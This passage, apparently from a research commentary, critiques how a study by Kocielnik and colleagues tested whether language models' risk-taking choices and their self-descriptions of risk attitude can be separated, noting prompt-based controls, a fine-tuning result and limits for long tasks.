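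The right control is to change the model's attitude to risk through text or training and measure both scores. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the material behind their vectors into prompts, the methods ranked similarly, which supports the broader conclusion. But they also cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on risky choices led models to describe themselves as risk-seeking, so training can link choices and self-descriptions. The games also involve single decisions, which the researchers read from the probabilities of the possible answers, so the same separation may or may not hold when a model carries out a long task.
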